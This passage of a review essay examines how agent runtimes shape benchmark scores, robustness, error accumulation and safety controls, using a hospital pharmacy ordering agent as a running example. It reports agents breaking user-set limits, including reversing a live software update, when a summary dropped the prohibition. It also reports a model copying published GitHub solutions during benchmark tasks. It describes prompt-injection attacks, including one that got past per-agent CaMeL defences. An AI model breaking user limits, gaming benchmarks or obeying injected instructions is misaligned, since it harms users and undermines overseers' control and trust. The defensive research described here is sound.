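| Range across models | 3.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | |

Switching runtimes changed a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models within a runtime changed the score by 2.5 to 5. Judging from the run records, this may be because models in the minimal runtime often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of earlier findings or broke something else. The full runtime flagged failed edits and ineffective tests before the agent submitted its work.

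On average, the variance between runtimes was 7.8 times the variance between models. Zhang and colleagues argue that for long tasks, the runtime often matters more than the choice among models of similar ability. Two of their design choices favoured this result. They chose models for their nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), which limited the variance between models. They also removed every aid they were testing from the minimal runtime, which widened the gap between runtimes.

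Changing the model can matter more than changing the runtime when the models are further apart in capability. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that with the same type of runtime, SWE-agent, the score on these tasks rose from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Claude Opus 4. That 24-point gain exceeds every runtime effect in the experiment. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to comparable models and do not present the ratio of 7.8 as universal.

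### How many of the ranking changes are noise

The models' ranking also changed with the runtime. GPT-5.4 led in the minimal runtime, Kimi K2.6 in the improved one and GLM-5.1 in the full one. Three pairs of models compared across three pairs of runtimes give nine comparisons, and the two models swapped order in six of them.

To judge whether these reversals are real, we need to know how much scores vary between repeated runs of the same setup. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured this by rerunning the same model in the same runtime. Typically, 13% of the 45 hard coding tasks changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass.

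If 13 tasks in 100 flip between two runs, each equally likely to go either way, the difference between the runs' scores has a standard deviation of √13, or about 3.6 points. Averaging two runs for each model reduces this to 3.6 / √2, so the gap between two models in Zhang and colleagues' table has a standard error of about 2.5 points. At the 7% flip rate Liu and Han saw on easier tasks, the standard error would be about 1.9 points.

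A gap needs to be roughly twice its standard error to stand out from noise. The differences of 8.5 to 13 points between runtimes easily meet this standard. Of the nine gaps between models, only GLM-5.1's 5-point lead over Kimi K2.6 in the full runtime meets it. Each of the six reversals depends on at least one gap of 2.5 points or less, so by this estimate any of them could be noise.

Zhang and colleagues' repeat runs suggest much less noise. In all nine cells of the table, the two runs differed by at most one point. With flip rates like Liu and Han's, the chance of nine pairs this close would be less than one in a thousand. Either this setup was unusually repeatable, or the two runs were close by chance. Even if the scores are as stable as they look, only three of the six reversals occur in both runs, because the other three comparisons were ties in the first run.

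The ranking also might not hold on other tasks. Liu and Han found that switching models changed the outcome of 26% of tasks. If the same is true here, the gap between two models measured on 100 tasks has a standard error of more than 4 points as an estimate of their gap on similar tasks. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a weak runtime lowers scores, but weak evidence that runtimes change which model is best.

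### Larger gaps, and runtimes that made no difference

Some published gaps are much larger. Zhang and colleagues cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which ran models in both SWE-Agent, a runtime designed for repairing software, and a general-purpose runtime. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks in SWE-Agent and 34% in the general-purpose runtime. GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%, and the gap for o4-mini was nearly 48 points. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 led GPT-5 by 22 points in both runtimes.

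METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no such advantage for specialised runtimes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the two commercial coding products with its own general runtimes, one of which is a simple loop like ReAct's. It measured time horizon, the length of task a model can complete about half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. METR then repeatedly resampled the results. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat the simple loop in 50.7% of samples, effectively a tie. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's other runtime in only 14.5% of samples, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

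The products may have been at a disadvantage because they are designed to be used with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a task by offering further help when there was no user. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) barely changed its result.

Liu and Han ran seven models in three production runtimes and reached a similar conclusion. On the 45 hard tasks, changing the runtime altered about 13% of outcomes, the same share that changed when they reran the same runtime. One of the runtimes, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a single command-line tool and doesn't shorten a long history, yet on average models did about as well in it as in Claude Code. This counts against a stronger claim by Zhang and colleagues, that recovery from errors is a property of the runtime and does not improve with the model. Recent models do much of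 the recovery themselves when given only a command line and its output.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in three runtimes on 642 tasks. Differences between models explained about nine times as much of the variation in outcomes as differences between runtimes, almost the reverse of Zhang and colleagues' ratio. The models were less evenly matched than in Zhang and colleagues' study, and none of the runtimes was deliberately weak. Two of the models also solved more than 95% of the tasks in every runtime, so a better runtime could add little. The third, Inkling, solved 84.1% in one runtime and 91.6% in another.

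Some tests still show larger effects of the runtime. *Mingbird* (2026) cites an experiment by Jason Starace on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks. Starace fixed the analysis in advance and found differences of up to 28 points for the same model.

These results are compatible if the runtime matters most when it leaves out or cuts off something the model needs. Liu and Han found a likely example with the model Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower on a larger set of tasks when run in OpenCode than in the other two runtimes. OpenCode did not prompt the model to continue when a response hit the length limit, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. Raising the limit seemed to help, but the improvement was not statistically significant. With a different model on the hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent. Runtimes that avoid such mismatches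 often have scores too close to tell apart.

The runtime can also affect cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each task cost three to four times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable improvement in scores. Claude Code cost more partly because it sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode.

### Abilities that a poor runtime hides

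The clearest example of a runtime limiting a model comes from ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at the benchmark's games. The official runtime discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the runtime also dropped the oldest messages.

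OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and a summary replaced old messages. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output fell to about a sixth of the earlier amount. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize found the same pattern in its own tests of later models. ARC Prize's standard runtime gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and lets the model keep written notes. An adapted runtime also preserves the model's private reasoning and compresses long histories. In November 2026, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, which it did in the adapted runtime.

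| Model and month of the result | Standard runtime | Runtime that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The table shows that both the runtime and the model contributed to GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, whereas The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the score to the runtime. The runtime accounts for the 37 points between Astra's two scores. But keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning raised its score only to 38.3%, so the model made a large difference too, even allowing for the different, partly private set of games on which ARC Prize tested Astra.

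ARC Prize now reports both scores because they measure different things. The standard runtime compares models under equal conditions, and its score can still rise now that the adapted score has reached its maximum. The adapted runtime shows what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it. It produces the higher score but lets observers see less of the model's reasoning, since ARC Prize can read the notes a model keeps in the standard runtime but not the private reasoning that the adapted runtime preserves.

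### What this means for testing

A high score shows that the model can do the task in at least one runtime, but a low score could be due to either the model or the runtime. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* treats this ambiguity as a safety risk. A poor runtime may hide abilities that a minor fix can make usable after people have already decided how far to trust the system.

Suppose a hospital tests an ordering agent in a runtime that discards the model's reasoning between orders. In the tests, the agent never splits a €9,000 order to avoid the pharmacist's approval required above €5,000, perhaps because it can't carry a plan from one order to the next. If the supplier later lets the agent keep its reasoning, the test results no longer apply, even though the model's weights are the same.

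A runtime can also make a model look more capable than it is. While preparing their benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model with internet access had copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, only 237 of those results held up. A runtime can also hide differences between models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a common type of runtime that performs every critical step and leaves the model to fill in templates, so different models score the same.

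The right runtime for a test therefore depends on the test's purpose. Comparing models requires testing every model in the same runtime, and preferably in several shared ones, with repeat runs to measure the noise. An evaluator deciding whether a model is safe to deploy needs to know what it can do in the best runtime available, which may be the developer's own. The result is still only a lower limit on the model's ability, because a better runtime may appear later.

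Retesting after every update would be impractical, since popular coding runtimes have more than two releases a day, according to research that Liu and Han cite. Most updates probably matter little. In the same research, 35 consecutive releases of one runtime did not significantly raise a fixed model's score, although they nearly doubled its token use. Testers could instead repeat evaluations when an update changes what the model remembers, which tools it can use or what it is allowed to do.

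## Robustness when control sits outside the model

An ordering agent that passes every test can still fail in use if the supplier rewords a tool description, the job runs for months instead of days, a wholesaler changes what its product codes mean, or someone hides an instruction in an email. Robustness is the ability to keep performing well despite such changes. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from reliability, which is consistent behaviour within a system's intended operating conditions.

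An agent can be robust to one kind of change but not to another. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* argues that external control makes agents fragile, and experiments support this for changes in the interface's format. But against hostile input, external control can provide guarantees that training a model does not. On long tasks, the outcome depends largely on whether the runtime can detect a mistake in time to correct it.

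### The same task in a different format

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured how much a prompt's format affects a model's accuracy. They wrote a grammar that generates equivalent formats, which differ only in details such as capitalization, spacing, separators and option numbering. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they sampled ten formats and recorded the gap in accuracy between the best and the worst. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest they found was 76 points, with LLaMA-2-13B.

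Larger models, more worked examples and training to follow instructions did not remove the sensitivity to prompt format. The format could also change which model scored higher. In 14% of cases where either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a different format. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a similar result for the chat versions of LLaMA-2, whose scores varied slightly more between prompts at 70 billion parameters than at 7 billion.

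An agent's interface also includes its tools, which can present the same set of actions in many ways. A pharmacy could have separate tools for ordering, returning and cancelling, or one tool with a field specifying which to do. It could accept an order in one call, or require one call to open the order, another for each detail and a final call to commit it. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, compared such formats on 2,748 requests in an artificial environment. Software translated every call back into the original action, so the agent could achieve the same results in every format. The researchers tested nine open models in 32 formats and two closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, in 13.

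Superficial changes, such as removing tool descriptions or reordering a tool's settings, made little difference to most models. Structural changes had larger effects. Merging all the tools in a subject area into one lowered the open models' success rates by a median of 19 points. Splitting an action across several calls reduced the success rates of many older models almost to zero, and only the newest open models performed well. The two closed models handled those formats better but did worse when the format exposed a large catalogue of tools. Each closed model's success rate varied by 32 points depending on the format.

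Interface sensitivity only partly explains some of these losses, because an action that takes five calls gives the agent more chances to go wrong than an action that takes one. Merging tools does not add these chances for error. In some failures, the model chose the right action but called it by its original name, and the runtime rejected the call. A runtime that accepted the original name could have carried out the action.

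Liu and colleagues also tested whether training helps. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with reinforcement learning, either on the original format alone or on a mixture of seven formats.

| Tool format | Success before training | After training on the original format | After training on seven formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 82% | 81% |
| Tools merged | 36% | 47% | 79% |
| Open, fill in and commit | 28% | 30% | 62% |
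| Look up each tool before using it | 7% | 13% | 75% |

Training improved success only on the kinds of format change the model had practised, including new combinations of them. This weakens the argument that learning from the results of actions makes an agent less dependent on its interface, although a larger model or a wider range of formats might generalise better. A change outside the model also helped. Adding one sentence to the prompt to explain the look-up rule raised success in the format that used this rule from 7% to 52% without any training, but someone first had to know that the rule was causing failures.

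### When the environment changes

The information an agent relies on can also be incomplete, cluttered or wrong. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) took 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks and altered one thing at a time: the user's request, the written procedures, the history from earlier work or the tool descriptions. For each of these, it removed information the agent needed, added irrelevant information or inserted an error. Every task remained solvable, though some required the agent to ask for the missing information.

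Ten recent models attempted the tasks in the same runtime. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a set of tasks from banking, consulting and law, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, which involves a range of software applications. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 6% of its original score on APEX-Agents and 13% on Toolathlon, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 88 to 47 on APEX-Agents. The three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others on average, but the link between capability and robustness was not statistically significant. Each benchmark had only 25 original tasks, so the losses for individual models are also imprecise.

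Among the changes to tools, a false description did about four times as much damage as adding or removing a tool. A call to a missing tool returns an error, but a call based on a false description goes through without alerting the agent. For example, if a wholesaler starts packing 20 vials to a box but the tool description still lists 10, an agent that needs 400 vials will order 40 boxes and receive 800. Xu and colleagues examined 30 runs, covering 13 tasks, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a changed version of a task it had completed in its original form. The model rarely questioned the altered information.

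A runtime can handle changes that break a call. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) gives examples of trained agents that kept calling an old tool after its interface had changed. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) studies one remedy, in which the runtime checks every call against the current format and returns any errors to the model.

Well-formed calls are not enough, though. In a small pilot with one model, *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (2026) found that strictly defined formats led to fewer badly formed calls than prose documentation, but the agent completed none of its tasks with either. To catch the mistake about the boxes, the runtime would need a different kind of check, such as comparing the number of vials delivered with the number the pharmacy wanted.

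### How small errors add up

If an agent completes each step correctly with probability p, the steps are independent and one error ruins the task, it completes t steps with probability

p × p × … × p = pᵗ

At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to find the longest task an agent can complete half the time, which is ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps, where p is the accuracy per step. This gives 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show up in a test of single steps, lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long.

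To test whether real models follow the formula, Sinha and colleagues gave them a task that was difficult only because of its length. Each model had a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. In each turn, it received a word and had to add that word's number to a running total. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, all but the smallest almost always got the first turn right. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have taken about 69 turns to fall to 50%.

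Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because of the model's own mistakes. When the researchers replaced the earlier answers with correct ones, accuracy at turn 100 was much higher, and when they inserted more errors, it dropped. A model trained to continue text may treat a history full of errors as a pattern to continue. This is related to the problem of models mistaking their own actions for evidence, but it involves no hidden fact. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this weakness. GPT-5, released in 2025, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single reply, compared with 432 for the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet. By the formula, 2,100 steps correspond to an accuracy of about 99.97% per step.

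### Learning from logs and learning from corrections

An early mistake can also take an agent into situations its training never covered. If a model learns to order vials by copying a pharmacist's log, and the pharmacist never let stock fall below 100, the log contains no example of what to do when only 20 are left. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* lists this kind of compounding error as a weakness of models that learn from records of what people did.

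Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell worked out how bad the problem can get. Suppose a learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations the expert encounters, and each bad step costs at most 1. The chance that the learner first goes wrong at any particular step is at most ε. In the worst case, every step from then on is bad, which costs at most T in a task of T steps. Adding this up over T possible starting points gives

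extra cost ≤ T × ε × T = T²ε

With ε at 0.1%, the bound is 10 extra bad steps in a 100-step task and 40 in a 200-step task. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound, and in some problems the number of extra bad steps does grow this fast.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a method called DAgger that trains the learner on the situations its own mistakes create. In a pharmacy it would work like this:

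1. The pharmacist places orders for a while, and the model learns to copy them.
2. The model places orders in a simulated pharmacy, and the pharmacist writes down the right order for each situation the model gets into.
3. The developer adds these corrections to the data, trains the model again and repeats the second step.

If the trained model's error rate is ε in the situations it creates, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a bad order causes at most three bad weeks before the pharmacist could correct it, u is 3. With ε again at 0.1%, the bound is 0.3 extra bad weeks over 100 weeks and 0.6 over 200. The guarantee for the full training procedure adds a constant that does not grow with T. If an expert could not recover from a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the advantage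 over learning from logs disappears.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that learning from logs alone is better suited to long tasks than researchers had long inferred from the T² result. The older analysis started from the average error per step. The paper instead bounds the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in an episode, and this chance need not grow with the episode's length. A departure can spoil at most T steps, so the total loss in performance grows with T instead of T². No method of learning from corrections can improve on this without further assumptions about the policies being learned.

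The result requires the following conditions:

- Training uses the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models, which penalises the learner according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action.
- The learner uses the same policy throughout, instead of learning a separate one for each step.
- The expert's policy is among those that the learner could represent.
- The expert always does the same thing in the same situation. If the expert's choices are partly random, T² growth can return, except when mistakes are easy to recover from.

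In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall relative to the expert did not grow with task length, after the researchers adjusted for the larger rewards available in longer tasks.

A pharmacist's order log can easily violate the last two conditions. If it leaves out the infection-control team's phone calls, for example, two weeks that look identical in the log can have very different orders, so no policy based on the log could reproduce the pharmacist's decisions. Foster and colleagues' result weakens the general case against learning from logs, but it does not show that a particular log is good enough to learn from.

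### When checks and retries stop errors from accumulating

The 37% figure applies when nothing corrects a mistake. Suppose the runtime checks every step and allows one retry. If the check catches every error and a second attempt also succeeds 99% of the time, only one step in 10,000 fails, and the agent completes all 100 steps 99% of the time. If the check catches 80% of errors, the agent's success rate is 81%. If the check catches every error but half of the failed steps fail again, perhaps because the model has misunderstood the instructions, the success rate is 61%.

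Retries therefore help most when the check is accurate, the second attempt can avoid the first mistake, and the first attempt does no lasting harm. Software repair often meets these conditions, since an agent can run tests and undo a faulty edit before anyone uses the code. This may be one reason checks and checkpoints were useful in Zhang and colleagues' comparison of runtimes. A pharmacy can check an order just as easily before sending it, but a second order does not undo the first once the wholesaler has shipped the wrong medicine.

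Sinha and colleagues' experiment suggests that the runtime should also remove failed attempts from the history before the model continues. This is likely to matter most for models that answer without reasoning. However, an agent that cannot see its failed attempt may repeat it. A short note of what failed and why might avoid this while keeping most of the faulty text out of the input.

### Hostile input

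In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. Developers can train the model to ignore such instructions, or they can filter the text before the model reads it. These defences depend on learned behaviour, so they make attacks less likely to succeed but don't rule them out.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) instead has the agent settle its plan before it reads any untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the plan. Suppose a pharmacist asks an agent to find the lowest price for 400 vials in the wholesalers' emails and to order them if the total is below €5,000. One of the emails contains a hidden instruction to send the hospital's patient list to an outside address.

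1. The privileged model sees the pharmacist's request and the available tools, but not the emails. It writes a short program that fetches the emails, extracts the lowest quote, compares it with €5,000 and places the order.
2. The interpreter runs the program. When it needs to extract the quote, it passes the emails to the quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return an answer.
3. The interpreter records that the price and the wholesaler's name came from the emails, and it keeps this record for anything calculated from them.
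4. Before placing the order, the interpreter checks the security policies. One policy might be that any wholesaler named in an email must be on the hospital's approved list.

The hidden instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot send anything, and the program has no step that sends the patient list. CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add an action to the plan, even if neither model recognises the attack, although the text can affect which planned branches the program takes.

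CaMeL does not guarantee that the information is true. A dishonest wholesaler on the approved list could quote €1 a vial and win the order, unless the people who wrote the policies had included one that rejects implausible prices.

The design also makes some tasks harder. If the pharmacist asks the agent to follow whatever instructions are in the infection-control team's latest email, the privileged model cannot write a complete plan without reading the email. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all injections on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted attacks, while keeping task performance comparable. Peters-Gill and colleagues likewise describe the reduction in completed tasks as comparatively modest.

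However, the guarantee does not extend to groups of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicants' records from a database in which the researchers had planted an instruction to email the information to an outside address. A second agent put the summary into a message for the third, which sent notifications. The third agent treated the untrusted text in this message as a trusted request from its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added the email to its plan, even though each agent had followed its own rules.

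Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On an extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The benchmark's attacks rarely exploited the gap between agents, so the 0.2% rate is weak evidence of how often an attacker who knows about the gap would succeed. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, but the loss tended to be smaller with more capable models and was modest with the strongest. The researchers set no security policies, so the tests measured only whether attackers could change the plan, not whether they could misuse the data within it.

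### Limits in the prompt and limits in code

The pharmacy's €5,000 limit can be stated in a prompt or enforced in code. A stated limit works only while it is in the model's context and the model follows it. On long tasks, the runtime may drop the limit when it shortens the history, because a summary of progress can easily omit what the agent must not do.

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, tested what happens then. They gave five models simulated office and technical tasks in which the user had set a limit. Partway through half of the runs, they replaced the history with a summary that kept the goal but left out the limit. They also varied whether a tool that would break the limit became available. Every task could be completed or safely handed back without that tool. In the first six types of task, the agents broke the limit at these rates, with 300 runs for each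 combination:

| | Forbidden action unavailable | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Limit still visible to the model | 0% | 9.3% |
| Limit missing from the summary | 0% | 55% |

The zeros follow almost by definition, since an agent cannot take an action that the environment does not offer. They are still useful for design, because removing the forbidden action works whether or not the limit remains in the text. Stating a limit was less reliable than removing the action, since agents broke stated limits in 28 of 300 runs even when the limits were visible.

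The researchers then tried ten new types of task, all with time pressure and a forbidden action available. Agents took the forbidden action in 62% of runs when the summary of the history left out the prohibition, and in none of 250 runs when the full instructions remained. In one task, the user had asked the agent to prepare a plan for reversing a faulty software update but not to carry it out. After the summary dropped the second part, the agent reversed the update on the live system. On the four types of task with the highest violation rates, agents took the forbidden action in 87% of runs when the summary omitted the prohibition and in none when the summary kept it.

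Ying and colleagues removed the limits on purpose, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary summaries lose them. The 87% figure also comes from tasks they selected because violations were common, and two of the three groups in that comparison reused earlier runs. A person given the same incomplete summary might act the same way, since it omits the limit that forbids the action. A cautious agent could still ask before doing something drastic, and the models differed widely in how cautious they were. When the limit was missing in the ten new types of task, Hy4-preview stayed within it in 70% of runs and MiniMax-M2.7 in 8%.

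A runtime can help preserve stated limits by copying them word for word into every new input. This removes the risk that a summary will omit or distort them, but the limits still work only if the model follows them. For an action with serious consequences, such as a large order, a check in code is safer.

### Typed limits in a business application

In a small test, Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, found that enforced limits made an agent more useful, even though such limits block some of what an agent tries to do. They connected GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive older model, to a business application for managing clients. Each action the model could request had a typed contract, which defined in code what information the action needs, who may perform it and how the application carries it out. The model received only the actions that the current user could perform.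 The runtime checked each request before it had any effect, prompted the user to choose when a name was ambiguous and held sensitive actions for approval.

The full system completed 23 of 25 tasks and made no unsafe changes. Without the permission filter, the checks and the approval step, it completed 17 and made two unsafe changes. In one task, a user asked it to update John's phone number when there were three clients named John. The full system listed all three and let the user choose. Without those controls, the model picked the wrong John and reported success.

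The checks also gave the model better information about its mistakes. When a request to create a client lacked an email address and a phone number, the full system listed the missing fields, and the model asked the user for them. Without the checks, the application returned only a general failure message, and the model guessed until its third attempt succeeded. A check that returns the reason for a rejection can therefore help an agent recover and keep errors from accumulating.

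However, the test is weak evidence of how much typed limits would help in general. The researchers ran each task once in each condition and designed many of the tasks to provoke failures. They switched off the three protections together, so the effect of each is unknown. People also stepped in on 8 of the 25 tasks with the full system and on none without the protections. Of the six additional tasks that the full system completed, three involved ambiguous names, where a person chose the right record, and two involved several linked actions, where a person approved the plan. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from human help. A stronger model might also have asked which John the user meant without prompting from the runtime.

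The application's own security rules were active in both conditions but could not prevent the unsafe changes, because the user had permission to edit clients and the requests were in the correct format. A pharmacy's spending limit has the same weakness. It will stop a €9,000 order but accept a €900 order for the wrong medicine, because it checks only the price and has no information about what the wards need.

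## Integrated agents: control learned by the model

An integrated agent would learn from the results of its own orders to judge what the wards need, so no one would have to write that check into the runtime. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* bases its case for this design largely on a comparison with brains.

### The argument from brains

The argument has four steps:

1. Brains evolved to control behaviour, and prediction developed because it improved that control.
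2. Control in brains is layered, and the layers are densely connected.
3. A text interface can't carry all the information that steady control needs.
4. Robust autonomy may therefore require control that the system has learned.

The bacterium *E. coli* has no nervous system, but it senses chemicals around it and biases its movement towards higher concentrations of useful ones. Nervous systems later added better senses, movement plans and predictions, which helped animals act despite delays and incomplete information. Neuroscientists disagree about how brains predict, but Weinreb and Sainburg argue that the main theories agree that brains keep predictions only insofar as they improve action. By contrast, a language model first learns to predict text as an end in itself, and developers then use its predictions to choose actions.

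However, how a system was trained does not determine what it can do now. In the ordering problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, a forecaster trained only for accuracy supports the best possible orders. Richens and colleagues' theorem also implies that a broadly capable agent encodes a predictive model however it was trained. Training matters more when prediction leaves out something a model can learn only by acting, as when it wrongly treats its own orders as evidence about the wards.

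The second premise is about the structure of the brain. Circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem stabilise posture and breathing, while loops through the basal ganglia help choose between competing actions. The cerebellum uses errors to calibrate movement, and chemical signals adjust learning and motivation across many regions. The cortex influences these older systems without replacing them, and each system keeps its own state and learns in its own way.

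Weinreb and Sainburg caution that much of this organisation may reflect the brain's energy supply, development and evolutionary history rather than the minimum requirements for intelligence, and they do not argue that AI agents must become more like brains. The layers also show why dividing up the work is useful, since spinal neurons can control muscles without information about where the animal is going. The comparison therefore supports richly connecting the parts more than merging them into one network.

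The third premise is about those connections. In a brain, the systems that choose actions have continuous access to signals about arousal and movement errors. In a Cartesian agent, the model's confidence or its weighing of downsides can affect the runtime only after the model turns it into words or tool settings. Neuroscience gives designers only partial guidance on which of these variables matter.

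How much this limits an agent depends on the task. A pharmacy's ordering rule may need just one number from the forecaster each week. But a robot arm that corrects its grip 50 times a second would have to make 50 corrections without new instructions if it relied on a language model that takes a second to reply. Engineers could let a fast controller handle the grip while the language model chooses what to pick up. They can also pass something richer than text between calls, as Codex does with its encrypted summary.

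Even if text is too narrow, the conclusion follows only if engineered control cannot be robust in some other way. The base-stock rule compensates for forecasting errors without learning anything. Weinreb and Sainburg acknowledge that world models are hard to learn from incomplete observations, that varied interactive data is expensive, and that developers cannot easily correct a learned system by adding a well-specified tool. Their argument is most persuasive for tasks that require fast reactions to conditions nobody has listed in advance, such as catching a falling vial, and less persuasive for tasks such as ordering vials.

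### Learning a model of the world in order to act

Weinreb and Sainburg give MuZero and Dreamer, two families of reinforcement-learning systems, as examples of prediction in the service of action. Both learn a world model, a network that predicts what will follow from an action. A pharmacy agent built like MuZero would have three learned parts:

- One turns the stock records into an internal state.
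- Another takes that state and a possible order, and predicts the reward and the next internal state.
- The third estimates which orders look promising from a given state and how much reward will eventually follow.

A search algorithm uses these parts to explore sequences of orders, such as 300 vials this week and 200 next week. The agent places the first order from a promising sequence, observes the result and searches again. Training makes the predicted rewards match the actual ones and brings the network's suggested actions closer to those the search preferred. The model can ignore details that never affect the reward, such as the colour of a label, because it does not have to reproduce the records.

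This saves effort but ties the model to its original goal. If the reward ignored waste, the internal state might leave out expiry dates, and a hospital that later wanted to reduce waste might have to retrain the whole system. MuZero also keeps some control outside the network, because programmers wrote the search algorithm.

Dreamer learns to reconstruct its observations as well as predict rewards. It then trains an action network on sequences that the world model generates, and this network chooses actions directly when the system runs. A pharmacy's agent could practise thousands of months of ordering this way without risking a real shortage. However, if the model wrongly predicted that late deliveries always arrive eventually, the agent would learn to wait for late orders even when the wholesaler had lost them.

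A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts a compact description of what comes next instead of every pixel. To put a vial on a shelf, a JEPA-based robot encodes its current view and a picture of the goal as compact descriptions. A planner uses the model to search for a sequence of movements whose predicted description is close to the goal's. The robot makes the first movement, looks again and replans. If someone knocks the vial, the next image shows its new position, so the robot can adjust.

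A vision-language-action model takes images and an instruction and outputs movements directly. OpenVLA, for example, outputs each movement of a robot arm as a short series of tokens, which software converts into motor commands. Its original version learned to choose actions but not to keep a memory, because the only image it received was the current one.

All four approaches use feedback, so they may be able to recover from disturbances. Weinreb and Sainburg hypothesise that they recover better than engineered controllers, but this has yet to be established. A fair test would train an integrated and a Cartesian ordering agent on the same data, then disrupt deliveries in ways that neither had practised. In a similar trial by Baek and colleagues, where some deliveries were lost, a model that chose the orders did better than a formula. That model worked inside an engineered runtime, so the result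 supports letting a learned model choose actions but doesn't show that the runtime should be removed.

### A separate world model inside the agent

Xing, Deng and Hou (2026), in *Critique of Agent Model*, go further than Weinreb and Sainburg by arguing that genuine agency requires a system to have its own goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning. They call a system "agentic" if its competence comes from engineered workflows, and "agentive" if its abilities arise from within. In a comment posted with the paper, Deng writes that better agents come from "models that can harness themselves".

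The proposed Goal-Identity-Configurator (GIC) design divides large goals into smaller ones, maintains an identity that changes with experience, and uses a learned "configurator" to regulate its own behaviour. It would keep learning after deployment. Downes (2026) quotes the GIC paper on two forms of learning: updating the agent's parameters from real experience, and training on hypothetical experience that its world model generates.

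GIC trains the world model separately from the parts that use it, so prediction and control remain separate inside an agent that has internalised its goals. Both are learned, and people have not written the rules that connect a prediction to an action. A pharmacy's world model could predict both shortages and waste, and the agent could use it to reduce either. MuZero, by contrast, trains its model around one reward. Separate training could also remove one incentive to make predictions come true by controlling the outcome, provided that training does not reward the world model for the agent's influence on events.

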